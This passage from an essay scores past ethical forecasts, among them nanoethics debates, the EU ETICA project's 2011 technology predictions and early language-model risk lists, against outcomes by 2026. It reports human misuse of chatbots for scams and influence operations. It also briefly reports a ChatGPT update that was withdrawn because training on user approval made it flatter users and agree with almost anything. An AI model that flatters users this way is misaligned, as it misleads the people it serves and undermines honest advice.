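Two years later Nordmann repeated the complaint with Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip 2009) reversed the Toronto warning and argued that ethics had now moved ahead of the research. Discussions of thought-reading devices assumed that linguistics and psychology would advance as fast as sensors, which they rarely do. Meanwhile hospitals were about to monitor patients at home, which would change how patients deal with their doctors, but few nanoethicists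 took any interest. In one nanoethics book, the editors had argued that raising an irrelevant concern is less harmful than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores the other questions an ethicist could have studied instead.

They also explained why the imbalance might persist. A philosopher who debates a technology's dangers makes it seem more powerful, so its most visionary promoters are the first to ask for an ethical debate. They recommended that ethicists examine the quality of the promises and discuss particular nanotechnologies, since antibacterial surfaces raise different problems from smaller computer chips.

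Nordmann and Rip claim that most of nanoethics was too futuristic, but they do not count how many of the hundred-odd papers were, so the claim rests on their own reading. *Just a Cog in the Machine?* offers a little support. Two engineering doctoral students at Berkeley, who read nanoethics texts for a joint programme between 2013 and 2015, found the field often too speculative, and one of them found little about the risks that concerned him at work. They are only two readers, though they are the kind nanoethicists needed to reach.

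In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar rejects the premise that attention is zero-sum. He argues that it is an empirical question whether campaigning on one issue takes support from another or adds to it, and that the answer depends partly on political skill. He also argues that future harms may be worse than present ones, and that nobody can find out without studying them.

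Lazar is right about public attention, since someone who starts worrying about future agents may become more interested in the faults of present ones. But a philosopher who works for a year on the economics of molecular manufacturing cannot use that year to study nanoparticles, and a small field has few other philosophers to do it. Moving them to present problems would not guarantee useful work, though. Shelley-Egan and De Jong recall that DEEPEN, a European project that ran from 2006 to 2009, found that the "responsible development" of nanotechnology had become a kind of open-ended conversation in which everyone could have a say and no decision followed.

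Speculation can also reveal things that a study of the present would miss. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that it lets people raise questions and notice values that would otherwise be overlooked. The case of the retired teacher illustrates this. Someone testing a personal agent for an afternoon would see a competent woman approving sensible payments, and would recognize the problem only by imagining the third year.

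### Questions about people unlike us

Nordmann's third and most philosophical argument is that some questions about radically enhanced people make no sense, because nobody has a standpoint from which to answer them.

Suppose an ethicist asks whether people in 2060 should have greatly expanded minds. The ethicist could appeal to a fixed human nature, but people have always changed along with their tools. Judging by today's values is paternalistic, because the people of 2060 will have grown up with the technology and may value different things. We can't judge by their values either, because we do not know what those will be. The ethicist could also decline to judge and leave the question to the market, but that gives up on ethics.

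A better human being is no easier to define. Nordmann asks whether humanity would be better off with many more people like Gandhi, and wonders whether a crowd of them would start fighting. Since nobody can answer, enthusiasts end up discussing people as an engineer discusses a product, breaking them down into functions and asking for more of each, such as more memory, longer life or faster reactions.

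In 2014 Nordmann restated the argument as a contrast between two kinds of future. Rising sea levels are an extension of the world we know, and we can prepare for them using present knowledge. A society with mind-reading machines would be a different world, with different people in it. He calls anticipating its privacy problems "incoherent", because it would require knowing how society had developed in the meantime.

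This argument is most convincing for enhancement, which would alter the people who have to judge it. It is much weaker for most of the harms an AI agent might cause. A tenant without heating in January will be cold whatever her values. Even where values may change, we already make choices for people who will not share ours. Engineers who bury radioactive waste have to decide how safe it should be for people thousands of years from now. That may be paternalistic, but it is coherent, and leaving the waste where it is would also be a choice made on their behalf.

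Nordmann allows thought experiments, such as Descartes's demon who deceives us about everything we perceive. He also thinks we can judge an imagined society as an alternative to our own, provided we do not present it as a forecast. His critic Rebecca Roache counted thought experiments as speculative ethics, but Nordmann answered that people who use them know the premise is contrary to fact. If that is the difference, an ethicist who makes clear that a premise is hypothetical can discuss almost anything on Nordmann's list, and the dispute is about what the ethicist may conclude from it.

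Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, argues that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, as long as the author makes clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. He calls the result explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics, which tells people what to do. Explorative philosophy can clarify what we mean by a human being or show what a vision of the future assumes. On this view, a philosopher could not derive a law on brain implants from a scenario set in 2060. But speculation is a matter of degree. The proposal that the teacher name a second person to receive warnings depends on a forecast, but it takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so a designer could reasonably act on it with modest evidence. Explorative work can therefore lead to advice when following the advice would do little harm if the forecast turned out wrong.

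### Inside or outside the horizon

Lazar tries to define how far ahead such advice can go. His technological horizon is the boundary of the possible futures we can understand reasonably well from present technology and institutions. Within it, the ethicist holds today's institutions roughly fixed, supposes that a plausible extension of today's AI has arrived, and looks for features that would make particular harms or benefits more likely. The assessment is conditional, so the ethicist does not claim that the capability will arrive.

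Lazar's example is an agent built on a language model. Such agents might stall for years because they work in demonstrations but not reliably. They might learn to use a computer as well as a competent person, or far surpass people. Lazar can study each of these futures without choosing among them. In an economy where a few platform companies already have great power over their users, he expects agents to concentrate that power further, though he presents this as one tendency that other forces may offset.

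Lazar offers the method as an answer to two complaints he takes seriously. One is technological determinism, the belief that a technology's properties settle what it will do to society. Early writers about the internet saw that it could enclose people in bubbles of like-minded opinion and concluded that it would. Some people predicted that text written by language models would destroy democracy. Both groups paid too little attention to what people and institutions would do. Lazar's method handles this well because it involves considering institutions from the start and looking for places where people can intervene.

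The other complaint is that speculative ethics contributes to hype. To study powerful AI, an ethicist has to agree partly with the companies that profit from the belief that AI is powerful. Lazar is too confident when he answers that conditional projections "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype". Nordmann and Rip had described how even a careful debate makes a technology look more important, and a newspaper reporting on the debate may well leave out the "if".

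Lazar gives four conditions under which early assessment is most worthwhile: progress is rapid, research can reach the public quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and there are ways to influence them. He thinks AI meets all four, though he concedes that the second is contentious. Nanotechnology fell short on the last condition. Ethicists could advise on whether research should proceed, but they could seldom alter a particle to serve human values better. Developers can change how an AI agent behaves, so they can act on a good warning. This is a reason to expect more from the ethics of agents than nanoethics delivered.

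The hard case is an agent that does a whole job, sets its own goals and outperforms people at everything. Lazar asks whether such agents will come from systems relevantly similar to today's, and whether the rest of the world will look more or less the same when they arrive. He suspects that the answer to both is yes, which would put these agents within the horizon. He expects their designs to resemble existing ones and today's leading AI companies to build them.

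His first reason is weaker than it seems. He compares the resemblance to that between GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 model that works through problems at length before answering. But he also recalls that as late as 2022, many people thought truly mastering language would require general intelligence. Knowing GPT-2's design did not let them predict what its successors would do. An ethicist can avoid this problem by assuming a level of ability, but the analysis then relies little on the resemblance.

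The second test becomes harder to pass as the agents become more capable. Agents that replaced most office workers would change the tax system, the schools and perhaps the government, so an assessment that held these fixed would soon be out of date. Lazar recognizes this difficulty and suggests tracing how society would change step by step from its present state. Each step adds uncertainty, so questions about the distant future are harder to assess. We can already study questions about an agent's first year, such as who can switch it off, what it may sign and who pays for its mistakes. But we probably can't foresee what families or politics would be like after twenty years of such agents.

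Early assessment of questions inside the horizon is feasible, and it is urgent if the agents may arrive within a decade. Ethicists can propose particular safeguards and test them on present systems. Detailed recommendations on questions outside the horizon would be guesswork, so Collingridge's other remedies, such as keeping several technical options open, make more sense there. Lazar adds that ethicists can still examine what companies say they are trying to build. A company that promises a safe superintelligence, for example, should be able to explain how the public would control it.

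### What happened to Nordmann's examples

Brain decoding has advanced much further than Nordmann's scepticism suggested. In 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that a woman who had lost intelligible speech to motor neurone disease could communicate at 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain. That is about sixty times the 2006 rate and less than half the speed of ordinary speech. The electrodes picked up her attempts to move her mouth, so the system was not reading thoughts in Nordmann's sense. That year, a team at the University of Texas at Austin also used a brain scanner to recover the gist of stories that volunteers heard or imagined. But each volunteer had spent about sixteen hours in the scanner beforehand and could defeat the decoder by thinking of something else.

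Legislators have acted anyway. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and data drawn from it. Two years later its supreme court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells brain-recording headsets, to delete a former senator's data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. The consumer products these laws cover are mostly headsets that record crude signals through the scalp. Moor and Weckert's cautious version, about moods rather than thoughts, has therefore held up better than talk of mind reading. There is still little evidence of harm, and covert mind reading has not happened. The original warnings gave no timeframe, so they cannot yet be counted as false alarms.

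Molecular manufacturing has made less progress. Three chemists won a Nobel Prize in 2016 for making tiny molecular motors, but nobody has a machine that builds ordinary goods molecule by molecule. The forecast that Nordmann quoted gave a range of 20 to 50 years, or roughly 2027 to 2057, so it is too early for a final judgment. So far, nobody has needed a plan for the abundance that such machines would create, and the time ethicists spent on one looks wasted.

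Concern about nanoparticle toxicity, which Nordmann accepted, led to experiments and regulation. A 2008 experiment found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic. In 2022 the European Union banned titanium dioxide, a white pigment that contains some nanoparticles, from food after its food safety authority could not rule out damage to DNA. Most of this evidence comes from animals and cells, and the harm to people remains uncertain, but regulators had specific materials to test and products to restrict.

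Nordmann was wrong about artificial intelligence. He also listed criminal responsibility for machines among his shortened conditionals, and legal responsibility for software agents has since become a practical question. As for Bostrom's fifty years, 2050 is still more than two decades away, and given what agents can already do, nobody can now reasonably call human-level AI by that date incredible.

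So Nordmann put molecular manufacturing, which has not materialized, in the same category as brain interfaces, which have partly arrived, and AI, which is changing the world. Some of these differences were visible in 2007. Nanoparticles were already in products. Patients were using brain interfaces, which were improving at a measured rate, even if the workshop extrapolated that rate carelessly. Molecular manufacturing had neither a working prototype nor a trend. An ethicist who asked about prototypes and trends would have ranked nanoparticles, brain interfaces and molecular manufacturing correctly, but would probably have placed human-level AI beside molecular manufacturing, because the programs of 2007 showed so little general ability. Anyone who sets a future aside as incredible should therefore write down what would change that judgement, such as a program that can hold a conversation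 on any subject, and return to the question when it appears.

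## The ETICA project's predictions from 2011

Most of the warnings that Nordmann collected had no dates, so several are still unresolved. ETICA (Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications), by contrast, set a time frame. From April 2009 to May 2011, twelve partners in seven countries, funded by the European Commission, tried to work out which information and communication technologies would matter to society within 10 to 15 years, and what ethical problems they would bring. The 15-year limit falls in 2026.

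The ETICA researchers accepted that any of their predictions might be wrong and that they might have overlooked the most important technologies, according to the *Final Report Summary* published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research service. They still thought a shared picture of the future was better than waiting for problems to arise.

### From policy documents to a ranking

The team began with the plans of governments and research funders and the publications of research institutions. It reasoned that a technology in wide use in 15 years would already be in a laboratory, and that the people who wrote these documents had much of the power to bring about what they described. *Threats to Autonomy from Emerging ICTs* (Dainow, 2017) reports that the team identified 107 technologies, including speech recognition, mobile payments and nanobots. The team merged them into eleven groups,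 then checked the groups with technology users and the leaders of development projects, and against lists from other futures research.

Next, three ethicists at Delft University of Technology, Richard Heersmink, Jeroen van den Hoven and Job Timmermans, looked for ethical problems. They started with bibliometric analysis, using software to show which terms occur close together in the literature on computer ethics. If "robot" often appeared near "responsibility", they could investigate the connection. They then read the relevant work on each technology and organised the problems around its defining features, such as a robot's ability to move about and act by itself. They considered particular uses only when the features revealed no problems. They followed no single ethical theory and included whatever the literature called an ethical problem. Dainow estimates that the analysis contained about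 400 concerns. In *Normative issues workshop report*, Heersmink, Timmermans and colleagues (2010) describe a meeting in Tarragona where they presented the results to 44 people and asked for comments.

According to ITAS's *ETICA*, separate groups judged the technologies in the last stage from the viewpoints of technology assessment, ethics, gender and law. The lawyers reviewed 182 EU legal documents and found that legislators had barely considered the eleven technologies. The ethics panel compared each technology with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the opinions of official ethics committees, and rated how likely it was to raise issues of human dignity. An expert workshop then agreed on an overall ranking. Bernd Stahl of De Montfort University, who coordinated the project, presents this ranking in *How to Address Ethics of Emerging ICTs*.

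| Rank | Technology | Likelihood of a dignity issue | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ambient intelligence | Very high | Connected devices are common, but homes that run themselves are rare |
| 2 | Virtual and augmented reality | High | A minority product, used mostly for games |
| 3 | Future internet | Not listed | Billions of connected objects |
| 4 | Robotics | Very high | Common in factories, warehouses and war, and rare in homes except as vacuum cleaners |
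| 4 | Artificial intelligence | High | In general use |
| 4 | Affective computing | High | Unreliable at reading faces, but chatbots respond fluently to feelings |
| 5 | Neuroelectronics | Very high | Established treatments for a few illnesses; newer implants in trials |
| 5 | Bioelectronics | High | Routine in medicine, as in glucose sensors |
| 5 | Human-machine symbiosis | Very high | Mostly experimental, apart from medical aids |
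| 6 | Cloud computing | Not listed | The normal way to run large software services |
| 7 | Quantum computing | Not listed | Still mainly a research tool |

The evaluators set out to rank the technologies by the severity of their problems, but the criteria Stahl reports are how likely a technology was to come into existence and how likely it was to raise ethical debate. A technology that did grave harm without causing debate would have ranked near the bottom.

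Brey thought ETICA was possibly the most elaborate method of its kind, and he based the three levels of his own method on its distinctions. He had three objections. First, ETICA claimed to draw on futures studies, but most of its texts came from ethics and computer science journals, governments or companies, and used no forecasting method. Second, it assumed that the general discussion of future technologies gave as reliable a picture of the future as anyone could get. Brey wanted someone to test those predictions before ethicists relied on them, though he granted that the project had done a little of this. Third, most of the ethical analysis concerned generic features, with few descriptions of actual products. The robotics analysis, for example, covered only a few types of robot in detail.

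### The technologies

ETICA's assessors used artificial intelligence as their example of hype. They recalled that the field had been through two "winters", periods of disappointment after researchers had promised too much, and warned that exaggeration can distract people from a technology's promising core. Their history was accurate but a poor guide to the next 15 years. In the autumn of 2012, little more than a year after the project ended, a neural network built at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and investment in similar systems grew rapidly. By 2026 AI had changed more than any of the other ten technologies. ETICA deserves credit for including AI, but it ranked ambient intelligence, virtual reality and the future internet higher.

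The assessors made a clearer mistake about cloud computing. They saw it as a repackaging of old ideas, such as moving software from the desktop to a central computer, and doubted whether it would spread beyond certain applications or types of user. By 2023, according to Eurostat, about 45 percent of EU businesses with ten or more employees were paying for cloud services. Companies train and run most large language models in cloud data centres, so ETICA underrated both AI and the infrastructure it would need.

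The ETICA researchers correctly expected that quantum computing would not mature within about ten years. Dainow reports that they also thought it unlikely to affect society at all for 10 to 20 years. That was too strong, because people may have to prepare for a technology before it matures. The Delft team noted speculation that quantum computers would make existing encryption useless and force people to invent new methods. The US standards agency NIST published the first such methods in August 2024. Governments and banks have begun the long job of installing them, because a spy can store an intercepted message now and decrypt it once a suitable machine exists.

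Ambient intelligence, the home full of sensors and computers in Brey's worked example, ranked first, but only part of it has arrived. Amazon released its Echo speaker in 2014, and connected doorbells, thermostats and watches are now ordinary purchases. The original vision was of surroundings that detect what people need and provide it without being asked, but most of these devices respond to commands or follow simple rules. The phone, rather than an invisible system built into the home, became the device that collects the most information about people's habits.

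ETICA's sources help explain why ambient intelligence ranked so high. In 2001 an advisory group to the European Commission published scenarios of life with the technology in 2010, and European funders pursued the idea for years afterwards. A team that read funders' plans was bound to come across it often. This supports Brey's second objection, that the method took its sources' expectations on trust. His remedy, that assessors apply their own scepticism, has a mixed record within ETICA. When the assessors did so, they misjudged the cloud, which policymakers were also enthusiastic about, but judged quantum computing correctly. Two cases are too few to say whether the extra scrutiny helped.

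Some of the dignity ratings have held up better than others. The "very high" rating for robotics was justified. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use drones on a huge scale, and some of these can follow a target after losing contact with the operator, which raises the question of whether a machine should ever decide to kill. Neuroelectronics, meaning devices connected to the nervous system, and human-machine symbiosis, in which a device works almost as part of the person, still affect few people outside medicine. AI was rated one grade lower but now affects dignity far more often, for example when someone uses it to make a fake nude picture of a classmate. The panel considered what a technology might do to a human being in principle, and by that standard an implant looks more alarming than a computer program. To predict how often each technology would affect dignity, the panel would also have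 needed to estimate how many people would encounter it.

### Problems with robots

Stahl and Flick, in *ETICA Workshop on Computer Ethics*, summarise the Delft findings on several of the technologies alongside the views of participants at a 2010 summer school, who had read ETICA's descriptions and identified the ethical problems themselves. The robotics findings are also a good test for AI, since the evaluators considered the two so closely related that they gave them a shared rank.

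ETICA predicted that mobile robots would threaten privacy because they can collect data in new places. In 2022 MIT Technology Review revealed that workers in Venezuela, who were labelling pictures taken by test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner, had posted some of them online, including one of a woman on the toilet. The people in those homes had agreed to data collection but surely not to that. Robots remain a minor source of such harm, however, and the predicted victims have been harmed mainly through other devices. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US charges that it had kept children's voice recordings from its speakers after parents asked for their deletion.

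The Delft team also asked who would be responsible or liable when an autonomous robot caused harm. The problem they predicted has since arisen. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, though many people doubted that the driver was the right person to blame. There is a separate literature on the equivalent problem for software agents.

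Other robotics findings were good questions to raise in 2010, but they are hard to score because they don't predict a particular harm. The first was whether robots should have legal rights. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", but no such law followed. The second was whether engineers could or should make robots behave ethically. That question became practical in a way few people expected, since every large AI company now trains its models to refuse some requests.

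The team's remaining worry was competition between humans and robots. It noted that robots were already taking over work and causing unemployment, which was as much an observation about 2010 as a prediction. The team did not indicate which workers would be affected next, so the prediction is too vague to judge. Many of those who now fear for their jobs are translators, illustrators and programmers, who compete with software rather than robots. Retraining factory workers as programmers in response to the ETICA prediction might therefore not have helped them.

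### Machines that respond to feelings

Affective computing takes human emotion as an input, is designed to influence it, or both. The Delft team named four main problems. Systems might manipulate people into changing their behaviour. Somebody might build mass databases of emotional information. That information might reach third parties over the internet. And users might expect too much of a machine that seemed to understand feelings.

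Most of this was far from practical at the time. CORDIS reports that the amount of speculation behind the ethical problems "ranged widely". Some problems in robotics and affective computing seemed purely hypothetical because the technology was beyond the immediate reach of research. At the other extreme, many problems of the future internet were worse versions of existing internet problems.

Attempts to read emotions from faces have mostly been disappointing. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues concluded in 2019, after a large review of the evidence, that facial movements are not a reliable guide to what a person feels. HireVue, which sells software for job interviews, stopped analysing applicants' faces soon afterwards, and Microsoft withdrew its emotion recognition service from general sale in 2022. Since February 2025 the EU has banned most attempts to infer people's emotions at work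 and in schools. Dainow had argued that the greatest danger was that people would believe such systems worked when they did not, since there is no simple way to check whether a system has judged someone's mood correctly. Participants in the 2010 summer school had also doubted the accuracy of such systems, and this problem proved more pressing than the fear that machines would read people too well.

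Information about people's feelings did reach third parties, but people had usually typed it in themselves. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million over US charges that it had shared customers' data with Facebook and other advertisers, including that they had sought counselling. This counts as another form of the predicted harm.

The warning about expecting too much also came true in another form, with chatbots that convince people they are understood and work from their words alone. In October 2024 an American mother sued Character.AI, alleging that her fourteen-year-old son had become emotionally dependent on one of its chatbots before he killed himself. A single lawsuit cannot show how common such dependence is, but many people now describe a chatbot as a friend or partner. The prediction about manipulation is harder to judge. Chatbots can persuade, and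 some companies profit when users stay longer, but it is seldom possible to show that a particular person acted against their own judgement as a result.

The findings that ETICA's researchers considered hypothetical proved fairly accurate, though they came true in a way nobody had described. The findings about the future internet were safer but less informative. Most of them are only topics in Stahl and Flick's summary, such as trust, openness or the digital divide. The clearest exception is the warning that energy consumption would rise. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 percent of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency, and AI is now increasing that figure quickly.

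### What a more concrete question could find

The Delft team reasoned from defining features, while the summer school participants were drawn to the examples of particular uses. Stahl and Flick were pleased that the two sets of findings overlapped so much, but the differences are more useful for judging the method.

Participants worried that affective computing would lead to robots that learn how best to handle people, and to a society that gets used to obsequiousness. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. One cause was training that gave weight to users' approval, which is very close to what the participants had imagined. The summary of the Delft analysis contains nothing similar. Participants also thought that games companies might use players' emotions to identify the most addictive parts of a game. Companies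 now routinely identify these parts from records of what players click on and buy.

Hindsight helped select this example, so it is weaker evidence for Brey's third objection than it looks. The same participants wondered whether quantum computing could save humanity through teleportation, and whether people might end up living unknowingly in a virtual world while somebody farmed them for their resources. Thinking about uses produced more ideas, both plausible and far-fetched. A team that adopted the approach would need a way to keep ideas like the one about flattery and discard ones like teleportation. The obvious way is to ask whether any seller would gain by building the technology.

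Cloud computing shows that reasoning from features can also work. The Delft team observed that customers find it hard to leave a provider once their data sits on its computers, which points towards monopoly. Three companies now dominate the market, and since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to let customers switch. This is the most precise success in the exercise, because the team identified the harm, the people who suffer it and the reason it occurs. ETICA ranked cloud computing sixth out of seven technologies, and its own assessors doubted the technology's importance.

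### Misses

ETICA did not warn that companies would copy the work of writers and artists to train machines that could then compete with them. Stahl's list of recurring concerns includes intellectual property, but only as a heading. The closest finding is about "function creep" in the cloud, where data stored for one purpose is used for another. This describes the mechanism fairly well, but the Delft team was thinking of cloud customers' privacy. The people who sued AI companies were novelists, newspapers and illustrators who had lost control of published work, so this prediction is a miss. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

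The miss is forgivable, because in 2010 nobody had good reason to expect that a program would learn to write passable fiction from millions of books. There were some hints, since Google was already scanning whole libraries and authors were suing it, but that dispute was about searching the books and displaying extracts.

The omission of algorithmic bias is harder to excuse. Stahl's list includes access, power and cultural differences, but not the danger that a program will treat some groups worse than others, although Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had published a well-known paper on bias in computer systems in 1996. ETICA's gender panel, which reviewed more than 100 publications, concluded that AI and several of the other technologies had the potential to improve equality between men and women in the labour market. A few years later, Amazon found that an experimental recruiting program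 had learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", and abandoned it. This doesn't refute the panel's claim, which was only about potential, but anyone looking for risks to women should also have considered that these technologies could make equality worse.

Stahl describes his list as incomplete. Either problem may be somewhere among the 400 concerns, but if so, it did not reach the summaries that a busy official would read. ETICA's method makes such gaps likely, because it accepted as ethical problems whatever the literature presented as such, so its coverage followed the literature's. CORDIS notes that the team found almost nothing on the ethics of quantum computing or bioelectronics, and a great deal on AI, robotics and human-machine symbiosis. Philosophers had written at length about whether a robot could be a moral agent, but far fewer had asked how a hiring program might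 affect job applicants.

### Whether anyone acted on it

ETICA aimed to change how the EU handled research. Under the rules at the time, applicants for research funding filled in an ethics checklist, technical experts checked it, and a panel reviewed any project the experts flagged. Stahl sorted the problems ETICA had predicted by whether this process would catch them. He thought it would deal with established topics such as data protection but was likely to miss many effects on individuals and society. The project's governance researchers added that ethics tended to come in too late, when it could only approve a decision already made.

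The project therefore recommended that policymakers create a framework for ethical impact assessment, in which developers would examine a technology's likely ethical effects during research, much as builders study a road's environmental effects. It also proposed a public observatory to collect knowledge about computer ethics and warn legislators of new problems, and a forum where companies, campaigners and citizens could discuss them. The project turned its own findings into a wiki as a first step towards the observatory.

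Some of the project's influence is documented. Stahl and a colleague were among the first outside experts to address the European Group on Ethics, which was preparing advice on information technology for the Commission's president. According to the project's website, ETICA, many of the results went into a British framework for responsible research in computing. Ten years later Stahl reviewed the ethical framework for AI and robotics from SIENNA (2020), another EU-funded project. These are links between researchers and advisers, and none shows that a company changed a product.

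The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a requirement that resembles ETICA's main proposal. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private firms, including those that use AI to assess credit or price life insurance, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, how humans will oversee it, what harm it might cause and what they will do if that harm occurs.

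Article 27 differs from ETICA's proposal in two important ways. It concerns legal rights, a narrower subject than ethics, and it applies to the organisations that use a system, whereas ETICA wanted developers to do the assessment during research. By the time a bank assesses a credit-scoring program, somebody else has designed, trained and sold it. In Collingridge's terms, the bank has much less ability to change the program than the researchers did, although it knows much more about it.

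There is no documented causal link between ETICA and the impact assessment duty in Article 27 of the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain the duty, which the European Parliament added during the negotiations. Lawmakers also had closer models than ETICA. The EU's 2016 data protection law already required an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data, and Article 27 refers directly to that assessment. In 2019, the Commission's expert group on AI had recommended assessing effects on fundamental rights. ETICA may have helped make the idea familiar in Brussels, where it presented its recommendations at the European Parliament in March 2011. But it had borrowed the idea from environmental, privacy and equality assessments, so the AI Act could easily have included the same duty without the project.

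## Predicted harms of language models and biased algorithms

The ETICA team tried to look 10 to 15 years ahead. Researchers who assessed language models between 2019 and 2022 had an easier task, because the models already existed and the main unknown was how people would use them. As expected, their predictions are better on the whole.

### GPT-2 and the nine-month wait

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening text for a page or more, and declined to release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four possible misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. The model sometimes described fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects only about half of its attempts were reasonable.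 OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong.

OpenAI published a much smaller version instead. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and larger models generally write better. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe how OpenAI released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and outside researchers tested the larger versions.

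Critics objected immediately. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of press coverage about research that was "too dangerous to release".

The tests showed misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and each copy produced propaganda for the ideology it was trained on. At Cornell, people rated the credibility of text from the full model at 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the next largest model. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

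OpenAI could see only some of the potential misuse because, as Solaiman and colleagues noted, governments and skilled criminals are hard to observe. The people who discussed misuse on public forums had little technical skill, and OpenAI believed they were discussing it because of press coverage of its own announcement. The company's warning had therefore drawn attention to the misuse, though apparently among people who couldn't carry it out.

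OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably didn't prevent much harm. Researchers at Brown University built and published a similar model before OpenAI released the full version, and no wave of abuse followed that release. A more likely explanation is that GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages consistently. Staged release can also fail outright. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI tried a form of it with an image generator in 2022, but the model leaked after 12 days.

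The warning was wrong about GPT-2 itself, but OpenAI had written about "systems like GPT-2", so GPT-2's successors are a fairer test of the warning.

### What people did with stronger models

All four misuses have since occurred. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating service. It passed Indonesian men on to human scammers, who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men for larger and larger payments. Another group impersonated lawyers and the FBI's internet crime centre to rob people who had already lost money to fraud. Accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated batches of short comments, which other accounts posted as if from different parts of the world.

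The other two misuses are just as well documented. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that groups with suspected links to China used OpenAI's models to write phishing messages. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026), an Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real news outlets published under the names of invented journalists.

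The forecast was less accurate about why this would matter. In 2019 OpenAI's main concern was that language models would make fake content cheap to produce, but content is only a small part of a successful deception. In February 2026 the company reported that some posts from a single batch reached tens of thousands of people while others reached almost nobody, mainly because of the accounts that posted them. The romance scam relied on paid advertisements to find victims.

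The most striking case is a Russian operation, exposed by OpenAI in October 2026, that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Category 5, a level it had never given an operation it disrupted. Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, a use that nobody in 2019 had listed among the dangers. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that much of what the centre published was original work by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

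These cases all come from one company's investigations of its own service, so they leave out anyone it failed to catch and anyone who used a different model. Much of the evidence about results also comes from the culprits' reports to their bosses, which the culprits had reasons to exaggerate.

### Ten anticipated risks

Laura Weidinger and more than twenty colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, made a much fuller list. They called a risk observed if somebody had found evidence of it in a language model, and anticipated if nobody had but it seemed likely enough to deserve attention. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, marked each risk as one or the other. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, moved the anticipated risks into sections of their own. The 2022 paper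 gives the total as 21 risks but has headings for only 20, half of them anticipated. The list became influential, and *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of such taxonomies, used it as a starting point.

Weidinger and colleagues separated their predictions from their observations before anyone knew the outcome, which makes this an unusually clean test. They gave no dates for their predictions, but the 2021 version excluded risks that depended on capabilities several years away, so it is reasonable to look for results by 2026.

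Their standard for "observed" was low. They counted cheaper disinformation as observed based on laboratory tests and a student who wrote convincing fake news with GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. In the verdicts below, a prediction counts as borne out only if the harm or practice has occurred on a meaningful scale. The verdict is "open" where researchers have shown that something is possible but the evidence of harm is thin or disputed.

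**Malicious uses.** The taxonomy predicted that language models would help with malicious code, such as programs that keep changing to avoid detection. By October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, Russian-language groups were using OpenAI's models to refine tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. A month later, Google described an experimental program designed to rewrite its own code using Google's Gemini model. TechInformed reports that in early 2026 AI still could not reliably run long attacks without people, but the taxonomy had predicted only assistance.

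The entry on fraud mentioned scams that keep up a conversation with the victim, as the Cambodian one did, and cheating in exams. The Guardian found in 2025 that British universities had recorded almost 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24.

The prediction about surveillance and censorship was that AI would make repression cheap. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against critics at home and abroad. The campaign reportedly employed hundreds of people and used thousands of fake accounts, forged documents, and false complaints about dissidents' posts. The size of the staff suggests that AI had not yet made repression cheap. A leaked Chinese dataset that TechCrunch described in March 2025 is better evidence for the prediction. It contains 133,000 examples for teaching a language model to flag politically sensitive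 posts.

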